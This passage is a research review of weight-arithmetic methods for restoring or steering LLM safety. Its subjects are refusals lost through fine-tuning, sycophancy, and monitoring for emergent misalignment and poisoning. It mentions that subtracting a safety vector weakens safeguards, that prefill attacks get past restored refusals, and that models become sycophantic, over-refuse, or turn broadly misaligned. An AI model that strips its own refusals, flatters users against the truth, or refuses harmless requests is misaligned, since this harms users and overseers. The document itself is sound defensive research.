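Specialist models have a similar problem, because training on medical or financial text doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) proposes a remedy called MergeAlign, which uses three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pre-trained model θ, a specialist and Meta's Instruct model. It adds both weight changes to the pre-trained model in full:

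θ_merged = θ + (θ_specialist − θ) + (θ_instruct − θ).

The knowledge columns below give average scores on five tests in each field. The safety columns give the percentage of safe replies to prompts from BeaverTails and from a red-teaming collection, in that order.

| Model | Medical knowledge | Safety | Financial knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 / 29.7 | 74.5 | 79.7 / 53.0 |
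| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3 / 98.8 | 70.8 | 99.3 / 98.8 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 / 98.3 | 74.1 | 99.7 / 97.9 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 95.5 / 92.3 | 73.2 | 96.3 / 92.4 |
| Specialist trained with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 / 45.8 | 74.1 | 83.7 / 49.6 |
| Specialist trained with DPO | 59.5 | 68.5 / 39.6 | 70.4 | 68.5 / 35.1 |

The merged models were about as safe as Llama 3 Instruct and nearly matched the specialists' average knowledge scores. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The financial merge lost 7 points on questions about company reports and gained 9 on judging the sentiment of financial news. Neither safety test would show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions.

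ORPO, like DPO, trains directly on preference pairs. Both did much worse than merging, but the comparison favors merging because the preference training used LoRA and only 7,000 pairs, while the alignment vector contained all of Meta's post-training. Training all the weights with ORPO raised the medical model's BeaverTails score from 81.5% to 89.6%, and using a better dataset instead raised it to 86.1%. The results show that reusing a company's alignment work takes less compute and gives a safer model than a small training run, but not that merging beats preference training of equal quality.

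SLERP may score lower on safety simply because, on full weights, it acts like a plain average and keeps only part of each weight change. MergeAlign keeps both changes in full, and its results got worse when either coefficient was below 1.

The method also worked for a coding version of Qwen2.5 7B, but in the mathematics version it reduced safety and mathematical skill. The suggested explanation is that reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Heavy further training may also contribute, but it can't fully explain the failure, because Baumann and colleagues found severe loss barriers between Qwen2.5 models and their coding versions too.

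### What the two models must have in common

Adding a weight change makes sense only if every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokenizer. Transfer can still work when the vocabularies differ. When Huang and colleagues added a chat vector to Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, they left out the layers that depend on the vocabulary and halved the rest of the vector. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version.

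The models also need a shared ancestor, because the symmetries that can make averaging fail can also make a transfer fail. In the toy network, the weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give an output of 2. Adding the helpfulness vector (0.8, 0.2) to the first raises the output to 3.96. Adding it to the second gives (−0.2, −1.8), which lowers the output to 0.36. Reversing the vector's signs before adding it to the second would give the correct output of 3.96.

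Several methods attempt this kind of correction in real networks. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) rotates a task vector to fit an image model with different pre-training. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labeled examples to compute the new model's gradients, then masks the vector to match their signs. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) aligns the two models' internal activations and gradients, which allows transfer between models of different width and depth.

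A shared ancestor is not enough if the models have drifted too far since they split. Suppose further training has moved the target model by d. To second order, the effect of adding τ is

f(θ + d + τ) − f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ + τ) − f(θ) + dᵀHτ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is the error, and it grows in proportion to the drift. In the toy network, the helpfulness vector raises the original output by 1.96. After a drift of (0.1, 0.1) it raises the output by 2.06, and after a drift of (1, 1) by 2.96.

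Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested drift with checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same mathematics problems and added each weight change to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics for two of the targets:

| Source of the weight change | Added to the end of stage 1 (%) | Added to the final model (%) |
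|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, step 300,000 | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, step 600,000 | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1, step 929,000 | 60.4 (own change) | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, step 6,000 | 22.6 | **77.1** |
| Final model, stage 2, step 12,000 | 24.0 | 75.5 (own change) |

Adding the weight change from the nearest checkpoint to the final model worked slightly better than fine-tuning that model directly, while adding the changes from the two oldest checkpoints ruined it. The number of training steps is a poor guide to drift, because stage 2 was short but its data contained more science and mathematics. Distance can't explain everything, because the change from the end of stage 1 helped the final model but the reverse transfer didn't help, although the distance is the same. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred change.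 Alternatively, the later checkpoints may already have been better at mathematics, so fine-tuning improved them less and their weight changes carried less mathematical ability.

Finding the right scale α requires testing. Full strength was best for MergeAlign, but half strength was better for the fine-tuned Chinese model.

### Moving alignment to a new model version

Developers could save a lot of work if they could reuse post-training whenever they update a pre-trained model. Cao and colleagues added the weight change from Llama 3's post-training to the pre-trained Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance.

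That figure is less impressive when the merged model is compared with the two Instruct models. Across the twelve tests, it averages 75.9, compared with 76.2 for the old Llama 3 Instruct and 80.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. The transfer reproduced the old Instruct model's performance on the new base without improving on it. At the 8-billion-weight size, the merged model averages about one point more than the old Instruct model and 6 points less than the new one.

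Scores seem to depend more on the post-training than on the base model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues transferred weight changes in both directions between the old and new 8-billion-weight models. On competition mathematics, the new base with the old weight change scored 29.9%, close to the old Instruct model's 28.8%. The old base with the new change scored 44.7%, much closer to the new Instruct model's 50.3%. A transferred change therefore brings the strengths and weaknesses of the training that produced it, probably including any gaps in safety training. Both studies tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not refusals.

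### English safety training in other languages

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested refusals directly. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in one of four languages, and another copy of each on 2,000 English safety examples. They then combined the language and safety vectors by task arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful prompts in each language, as judged by Gemma 3 27B:

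| Language | Llama, language training only | Llama, with safety vector | Qwen, language training only | Qwen, with safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 57.9 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 50.0 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 33.0 |
| Telugu | 49.3 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 45.4 |
| Swahili | 58.5 | 44.8 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

The safety vector helped a lot in Korean but not at all in Swahili with Qwen. A second judge rated far fewer of Qwen's Swahili replies unsafe than the first judge did, but it also found that the unsafe share rose with the vector, from 27.9% to 31.8%.

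Merging probably did not cause the Swahili result. The English safety training reduced Qwen's unsafe replies from 21.9% to 1.9% in English, but in Swahili the rate went from 72.9% to 75.8% before any merge, so the vector had no improvement in Swahili safety to transfer. Shin and Hwang's own method, which chooses between the language and safety models layer by layer, had a lower average unsafe rate than task arithmetic but still left 74.3% of Qwen's Swahili replies unsafe.

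*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) offers an explanation. Harmful requests in English activate a characteristic pattern in the neurons involved in safety, but the same requests in languages with little training data often produce a different pattern. Amplifying these neurons' response then does little good, because it strengthens the wrong pattern. The paper proposes a small weight change that maps the patterns from those languages onto the English one.

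## Can a safety vector restore refusals lost in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can remove its refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. A copy of Llama given extra training on about 10,000 safety examples beforehand still went from 0% to 59.6%. Fine-tuning with LoRA mostly delayed the problem, as the compliance rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

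Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. Some innocent-looking examples may push the weights directly against the safety training, but models fine-tuned on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. In the fine-tuned models, words of refusal still became more likely from layer to layer, but words of compliance gained even more. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, though this is weak evidence because the final layer's activations almost determine the next word in any model. Still, if most of what the model learned about harmful requests survives, a small correction to the weights might bring the refusals back.

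### How RESTA works

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed such a correction, called RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). They assume that fine-tuning makes a useful change to the weights and also moves them some distance c against a safety vector τ_safe:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + τ_useful − cτ_safe.

The remedy is to add the safety vector back with a scale α:

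θ_restored = θ_tuned + ατ_safe = θ_aligned + τ_useful + (α − c)τ_safe.

If α = c, the damage cancels exactly. Nobody can observe c, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 for every task.

A chat vector would be a poor safety vector because it also includes the weight changes that made the model helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore took the aligned model's weights and subtracted those of a copy that had lost its refusals but kept most of its other abilities. Subtracting a safety vector from a model, instead of adding it, can weaken the model's safeguards.

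They tested RESTA on Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, programming, and school mathematics. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4:

| Fine-tuning | Test questions | Original model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| LoRA | HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
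| All weights | CatQA | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| All weights | HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

HarmfulQA is the fairer test, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used some of the CatQA questions to estimate the vector. Results were worse in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the vector lowered the LoRA fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, still above the original model's 10.2%.

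Task scores fell only slightly, by an average of 2.41% of their previous value with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning. Most of the LoRA drop came from programming, where the score went from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems.

These results show that the vector increases refusals, but they don't confirm that fine-tuning weakens refusals through the part of the weight change along τ_safe. Any weight change can be written as a part along τ_safe plus a remainder, so the decomposition alone isn't evidence for this explanation. A vector that makes refusals more likely would offset the loss whatever had caused it.

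### Sparing what the model has learned

The estimated vector can also contain changes unrelated to safety. Suppose one weight controls skill at a task and another controls refusals, and fine-tuning changes them by (0.6, −0.5). If the safety vector is (0, 1), adding half of it leaves a change of (0.6, 0), which keeps the new skill and restores the refusals. If the estimate is instead (−0.8, 1), adding half of it leaves (0.2, 0), which restores the refusals but removes two-thirds of the new skill.

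Later tests of RESTA found losses of this kind. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, used it on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning for three tasks. Their own method, LSSF (low-rank safety subspace fusion), adds only part of the safety vector. They feed 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model and find the directions in which each layer's output is strongest. A projection matrix P then removes everything in the vector outside those directions:

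θ_restored = θ_tuned + αPτ_safe.

In the two-weight example, a perfect P would delete the −0.8. The number of directions kept varies by layer, because some layers hold more information about safety than others. Each cell below gives the task score, followed by the percentage of CatQA questions that the model refused:

| Task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic (accuracy) | 86 / 12 | 69 / 72 | 85 / 100 |
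| Sorting Yahoo questions (accuracy) | 63 / 12 | 25 / 62 | 64 / 99 |
| Medical answers (overlap with reference) | 44 / 12 | 18 / 97 | 42 / 99 |

The fine-tuning data seem to have included some harmful examples, so this was a harder test than repairing the effects of harmless data.

Zhou and colleagues also extracted a vector from extra safety training and added its projected part to the ordinary Llama 3.1 Instruct. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, although this model had not lost any refusals in fine-tuning. Instruction following stayed at about 82%, whereas the extra training had reduced it to 35%. Most of the damage therefore came from the part of the vector that the projection removed.

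*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) instead merges only some layers and leaves the fine-tuning in the rest unchanged. It is designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. For each layer, it checks how well the fine-tuning change fits the directions in which the instruct model differs from the pre-trained one. If the fit is below a threshold, usually around 0.7 (1 is a perfect match), it takes a weighted average of that layer's change and the corresponding change from a copy trained on safety examples. The safety copy usually gets 10% to 40% of the weight. In Llama 2, SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 LoRA updates.

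The table averages their results for four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The "harmful" columns give the percentage of unsafe answers to one set of dangerous requests.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful | Medical accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4 | 12.2 | 69.1 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 63.2 | 25.9 | 77.5 | 20.6 |
| RESTA | 54.0 | 14.1 | 70.7 | 12.6 |
| Safety examples mixed into fine-tuning | 63.5 | 11.6 | 77.2 | 12.4 |
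| SafeMERGE | **64.2** | **8.7** | **77.8** | **9.2** |

RESTA erased about 9 of the 11 points that fine-tuning had added in mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues estimated its safety vector from different data because the original dataset was unavailable, but Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. SafeMERGE made the models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. This was possible because the safety copies had been trained on up to 2,500 extra examples and were safer than the original models. Djuhera and colleagues chose those copies by their scores on the same safety tests used to evaluate the method, which may slightly inflate its results.

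Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, calculate a separate correction for each fine-tuned model. Their update is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harmful,

where L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, which they want to raise, and H describes how sharply the loss on useful answers curves. Suppose changing either of two weights would raise L_harmful equally fast, but the loss on useful answers curves 100 times as sharply in the second. The update then moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. In practice they approximate H, and only for the LoRA weights, because the full matrix would be far too large.

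This reduced harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5 7B. Both models also scored higher in mathematics, though they fit the fine-tuning data slightly less well. But the restored refusals were easy to get around. Attacks that supplied the first few words of Llama's reply succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

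### Judgment or a habit of refusing

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) points out that a model could pass any test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. Tests of mathematics or medical knowledge would catch a model that refuses everything, but their questions rarely sound dangerous. A better check uses harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The main results for RESTA, LSSF, SafeMERGE and the curvature method include no such check.

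Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, ran this check on RESTA with Llama 2 7B Chat. Refusals rose from 8% to 66% on one set of harmless questions and from 5% to 42% on another. Attacks designed to get past the model's refusals also succeeded more often, at 40% instead of 24%. Here RESTA seems to have made the model refuse more indiscriminately rather than judge requests better. Their version of RESTA included fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which may have made the model easier to attack. Refusals of harmless questions barely changed in Gemma, however, and fell to about 2% in Mistral.

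Their own method, safety patching, adds two vectors. One comes from training that makes harmful answers less likely, and the other from training that loosens refusals. Added in full, the two would partly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep only about 30% of each vector and give priority to weights that matter for one vector but not for the other. They tested the result on attacks using requests that had played no part in training, and on 300 harmless questions:

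| Model | Successful attacks, before and after (%) | Harmless questions refused, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 → 7.5 | 4.7 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 → 13.5 | 9.7 → 6.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 34.0 → 15.0 | 23.3 → 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5 → 15.5 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

Both rates fell in all four models, so weight arithmetic can make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. General ability stayed about the same. But Zhao and colleagues patched released chat models, not models that had lost their refusals in fine-tuning.

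Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, worked on versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, starts from a refusal direction r, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. It writes this direction into a weight matrix W:

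W_new = W + αrrᵀΠW.

Here Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. Where the matrix used to output h, it now outputs h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The push along r should be strong for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones. Chhabra and colleagues report substantially better refusals with a negligible change in false refusals. This is the most direct evidence that changing the weights can restore selective refusals after fine-tuning, although r comes from activations rather than from subtracting one model's weights from another's.

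The choice of model that supplies the direction also matters. Chhabra and colleagues tested a simpler version of the repair, without Π, on a medical Llama 2. An automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time before the repair, 25% after a repair with the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, and 4% after a repair with the original model's direction.

### Would a few safety examples do as well?

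An alternative to adding a safety vector is to train the damaged model on safety examples. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were needed after fine-tuning on 5,000. General abilities changed little in models fine-tuned with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning, two of the four models lost 11 and 13 points on a yes-or-no reading test. The models in these results had received extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning, so ordinary chat models might need more safety examples.

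Guo and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models refused harmless requests, which is a real risk when the safety examples consist of refusals. They also found that starting every reply with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They take this as a sign that the models still recognize harm, because the phrase adds no new knowledge. But it would probably make the models refuse harmless requests too, so the result doesn't show that they can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

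The timing of safety examples may matter as much as their number. Djuhera and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the mathematics training of Llama 3.1. On the same harmful requests that Guo and colleagues used, the model gave unsafe answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% without the examples. Mixing in 2,500 lowered the rate to 7.2%. The two studies used different judges and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Safety training after fine-tuning has a plausible advantage over a safety vector, because it starts from the fine-tuned model's current weights and so avoids the drift error that affects transfers between model versions. A safety vector is subject to that error because it comes from the aligned model.

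For a single model that a developer can still train, a short round of safety training is therefore the simpler choice, as long as it includes harmless requests with helpful answers. A safety vector is more useful when there are many models to repair. A company that hosts thousands of customers' versions of one model could estimate the vector once and add it to each version without the customers' data or further training. It could also adjust the strength for each customer. SafeMERGE's safety copy can be reused in the same way, and SafeMERGE's results suggest that customers' models would lose less of what they had learned than with RESTA. However, most of the models in these experiments had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether refusals in much larger models are as easy to lose or restore.

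## Can weight arithmetic raise or lower a single trait such as sycophancy?

RESTA's safety vector is the difference between an aligned model and a copy that has lost its refusals. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use the same kind of contrast for other traits, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their method, contrastive weight steering, has four steps:

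1. Ask a model simple questions, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to show its opposite.
2. Remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. The copies' weights are θ⁺ and θ⁻.
3. Subtract them to get a direction for the trait, w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.
4. Add a scaled copy of this direction to the target model, θ_new = θ + αw, with a negative α to weaken the trait.

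The target can be the original model or a later fine-tuned version of it.

### What the contrast cancels

Both copies start from the same weights, so w is also the difference between their task vectors. Suppose each run makes some changes c that have nothing to do with the trait, such as learning the topic and length of the answers, and moves the trait by t in one direction or the other:

τ⁺ = c + t, τ⁻ = c − t, so w = τ⁺ − τ⁻ = 2t.

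Suppose, for example, that one weight controls the length of answers and another controls agreement with the user. The sycophantic copy changes them by (0.6, 0.4) and its opposite by (0.6, −0.4). Subtracting the sycophantic task vector from a model would reduce agreement but also shorten the answers. Subtracting the opposite copy's changes from the sycophantic copy's gives a contrast of (0, 0.8), and subtracting half of this contrast from the model reduces agreement by the same amount without affecting length. *Personality Vector* (2025) uses a single task vector for each personality trait, so the vector also includes whatever else the model learned from the training dialogues.

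The contrast cannot cancel anything that always accompanies the trait. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer in tone, w will contain warmth too. Random differences between the two runs remain too, though training both copies on the same questions in the same order should reduce them.

### How this differs from activation steering

The main alternative is activation steering, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its weights. It adds a multiple α of a vector v to the activations h at a chosen layer, giving h + αv. Fierro and Roger tested a version in which v is a persona vector, which Lambert defines as the difference between the average activations on responses with and without the trait.

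Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show how the two methods are related. For a small α, adding αw to the weights changes the activations for an input x by approximately

α · ∂h(x)/∂α.

This change depends on x, whereas activation steering normally adds the same vector for every input. The single vector that best approximates this change, in the least-squares sense, is its average over many inputs.

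Averaging a weight change's effect across prompts can lose what makes a model sycophantic. For example, a weight change might make a layer copy the user's suggested answer by adding (1, 0) when the user suggests A and (0, 1) when the user suggests B. If both suggestions are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which favors neither answer. Activation steering could still help against sycophancy, because adding a vector can affect how later layers treat the suggestion.

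Small models can learn to copy the user's suggested answer. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, fine-tuned three pairs of 270-million-weight Gemma 3 models. Both models in each pair saw the same questions in the same order, but one learned to give the correct answer and the other learned to give the answer the user had suggested. When the models chose an answer, one attention head in the honest models drew mostly on the question, while the same head in the sycophantic models drew mostly on the user's suggestion.

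Kunda and colleagues compared the methods on three writing styles, using Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 4 models. The table shows how often a classifier found a requested style in the responses, averaged over requests for one, two or all three styles:

| Method | Overdone analogies (%) | Bullet points (%) | Archaic language (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
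| Activation vectors derived from the task vectors | 20.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Best standard activation method (Linear-AcT) | 1.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.1 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 27.4 |

The weight changes covered every layer, but the activation methods changed only one, so part of the gap comes from the extent of the intervention. The comparison also used ordinary task vectors, not contrasts, and measured style rather than sycophancy. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that weight and activation changes can express different functions, and that training both together works better than training either alone.

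### Four tests of contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger tested whether a direction learned from a narrow set of questions would work in unfamiliar situations. On sycophancy questions unlike the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak, and weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. This matters because a model can sound more independent while still endorsing the user's mistake.

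They also tried to repair a model that had learned to rely on the user. They fine-tuned it to find greatest common divisors from prompts in which the user proposed an answer. The proposed answer was always right in training, so copying it worked as well as doing the arithmetic. When they tested the model on prompts where the proposed answer was always wrong, weight steering against sycophancy again did better than activation steering.

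A third experiment steered models toward "evil" behavior, then tested them on multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. Weight steering generalized better when the models answered directly. When they reasoned in writing first, the results depended heavily on the exact prompt format, and activation steering more often produced final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

In the last experiment, Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model on school mathematics, where it never needed to refuse, and then tested whether it would refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The only safety examples available were blatantly harmful questions that looked nothing like the test requests. Weight steering based on these examples restored refusals, while activation steering did not. But ordinary mixed training, which adds the safety examples to the mathematics data, also generalized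 surprisingly far. Steering, like safety vectors, therefore makes most sense when the developer no longer controls the fine-tuning.

These tasks were simple and controlled, and persona vectors were the only kind of activation steering in the comparison. Fierro and Roger describe their results as a lower bound on what weight steering can do, because they made little effort to optimize it. The results could also understate what activation steering can do.

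### An independent test on refusals

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, applied contrastive weight steering to refusals. They trained one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with the same requests, then added the difference to the original model. They also developed a restricted version that first estimates which parts of the network cause refusals and changes less than 5% of the weights. In the table, each cell for Gemma 3 4B gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmful ones:

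| Type of request | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.0 | Restricted version | Refusal training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 | 2.8 / 90.8 | 57.0 / 99.8 |
| Hate speech | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 | 1.2 / 91.0 | 18.6 / 99.6 |
| Medical advice | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 | 9.6 / 52.2 | 83.4 / 99.4 |
| Legal advice | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 | 11.2 / 36.8 | 90.8 / 99.2 |
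| Sexual content | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 | 3.2 / 74.2 | 68.6 / 99.6 |

The unmodified model refused 0.4% of the harmless requests. Weight steering was fairly selective at α = 1.0, but at α = 1.5 refusals of harmless requests had risen by around 30 percentage points or more for three of the five categories. Kasliwal and colleagues call this rise a cliff and use it to argue for their restricted version. At α = 1.0, however, ordinary weight steering was about as selective as the restricted version, and for sexual content it refused more harmful requests while refusing almost the same share of harmless ones. The rise is therefore mainly a reason to tune α for each category.

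The last column comes from a copy trained only to refuse. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute its many false refusals to the lack of an opposing signal, but the contrast did little better in most categories once α was high enough to refuse nearly every harmful request. Much of the contrast's advantage may come from being adjustable. A fair test of the contrast itself would also scale down the task vector from refusal training, but they did not try this.

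With activation steering, this model refused 68% of harmless requests, and the other five refused between 22% and 50%. A conditional version, which adds the vector only when the prompt looks harmful, was sometimes much better. On crime requests, Llama 3.1 8B with conditional steering refused 1.8% of harmless prompts and 81.8% of harmful ones. With contrastive weight steering limited to one type of weight matrix, it refused 15.4% and 86.0%, and when only selected parts of those matrices were changed, it refused 2.6% and 83.6%. Weight steering is therefore not generally better than every form of activation steering, although it needs no extra computation once the model is in use.

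General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models that Kasliwal and colleagues tested most fully, but instruction following fell by as much as 8.5 points. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss such a loss. Kasliwal and colleagues leave open whether their restricted method would work for sycophancy, which has less obvious verbal signs than refusal.

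### Is sycophancy a single trait?

A single direction can control sycophancy only if the different forms of sycophancy have enough in common. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested this with two activation vectors, one for agreeing with false facts and one for agreeing with opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the matching vector varied factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, but steering with the other vector varied them by only 11 and 19. A weight direction learned from one kind of sycophancy might also work less well on another.

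Other results on activation steering are also mixed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that reliably controlled whether two small models gave in when users pushed back. It also cites work in which vectors for skeptical personas reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector made specifically for sycophancy, without reducing accuracy when the user was right. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) likewise reports that ready-made persona vectors rival targeted ones.

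Another weight edit needs no contrasting examples. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* examines eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights and, in ten of them, traces sycophancy to the strongest directions of one weight matrix. Shrinking the dominant direction steadily reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, but shrinking it too far harmed other abilities. Amplifying it made models sycophantic on neutral inputs.

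### Watching for a trait during training

A trait direction can also serve as a warning. Let τ be the weight change from a training run. Its cosine similarity with w is

cos(τ, w) = τ · w / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 if the run moved the weights exactly along the trait direction and 0 if the two are unrelated. Most real values should be small. Two random directions among a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size, so even 0.05 would be far from chance. Harmless runs can have some similarity too, so a developer needs control runs to decide what counts as high.

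Fierro and Roger applied this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 20% misaligned responses from GPT-4o after training on insecure code. In Fierro and Roger's experiments, similarity to an "evil" direction distinguished runs on misalignment datasets from control runs, with a few exceptions. The method doesn't need a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it might catch problems that ordinary tests fail to trigger. But Fierro and Roger caution that a single, possibly unreliable number gives a developer little to act on.

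The fine-tuning method may affect how well such a monitor works. Fierro and Roger used LoRA partly because it worked better for monitoring than training all the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports related evidence from activations, where LoRA training on insecure code moved a model with 32 billion weights toward a misaligned persona. The shift's similarity to that persona declined as LoRA's rank increased and became negative when all the weights were trained on the same data. A monitoring threshold set using LoRA runs could therefore fail when all the weights are trained.

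Using the direction to correct a training run in progress is also risky. In another experiment described there, steering activations away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Training may have adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering, making the trait stronger once the steering stopped. Earlier work on persona vectors instead steered toward the unwanted trait during training, which reduced the pressure to encode it in the weights.

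Activation-based monitors have been tested in more detail. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tracked seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of misaligned cases and gave false alarms in 2.0% of harmless ones. On another dataset, harmless training also caused large shifts, but the pattern across all seven traits still distinguished it from dangerous training. Weight-based monitors might also work better if they tracked several directions.

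Other approaches examine weights without choosing a trait in advance. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the strongest directions in the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and reports that they correspond closely to newly learned behavior. In Kundu's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six attempts, mainly by calculating which model's attention heads copied answer labels more strongly. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts in an earlier study, though it may have had less information about the models' vocabulary. Kundu's test had only three pairs of models, and the sycophantic ones had learned to copy a label, which is easier to find in the weights than subtle flattery. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave Astra small models trained on malicious data. Astra flagged a model poisoned during its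 original training in all ten attempts, but flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only seven.

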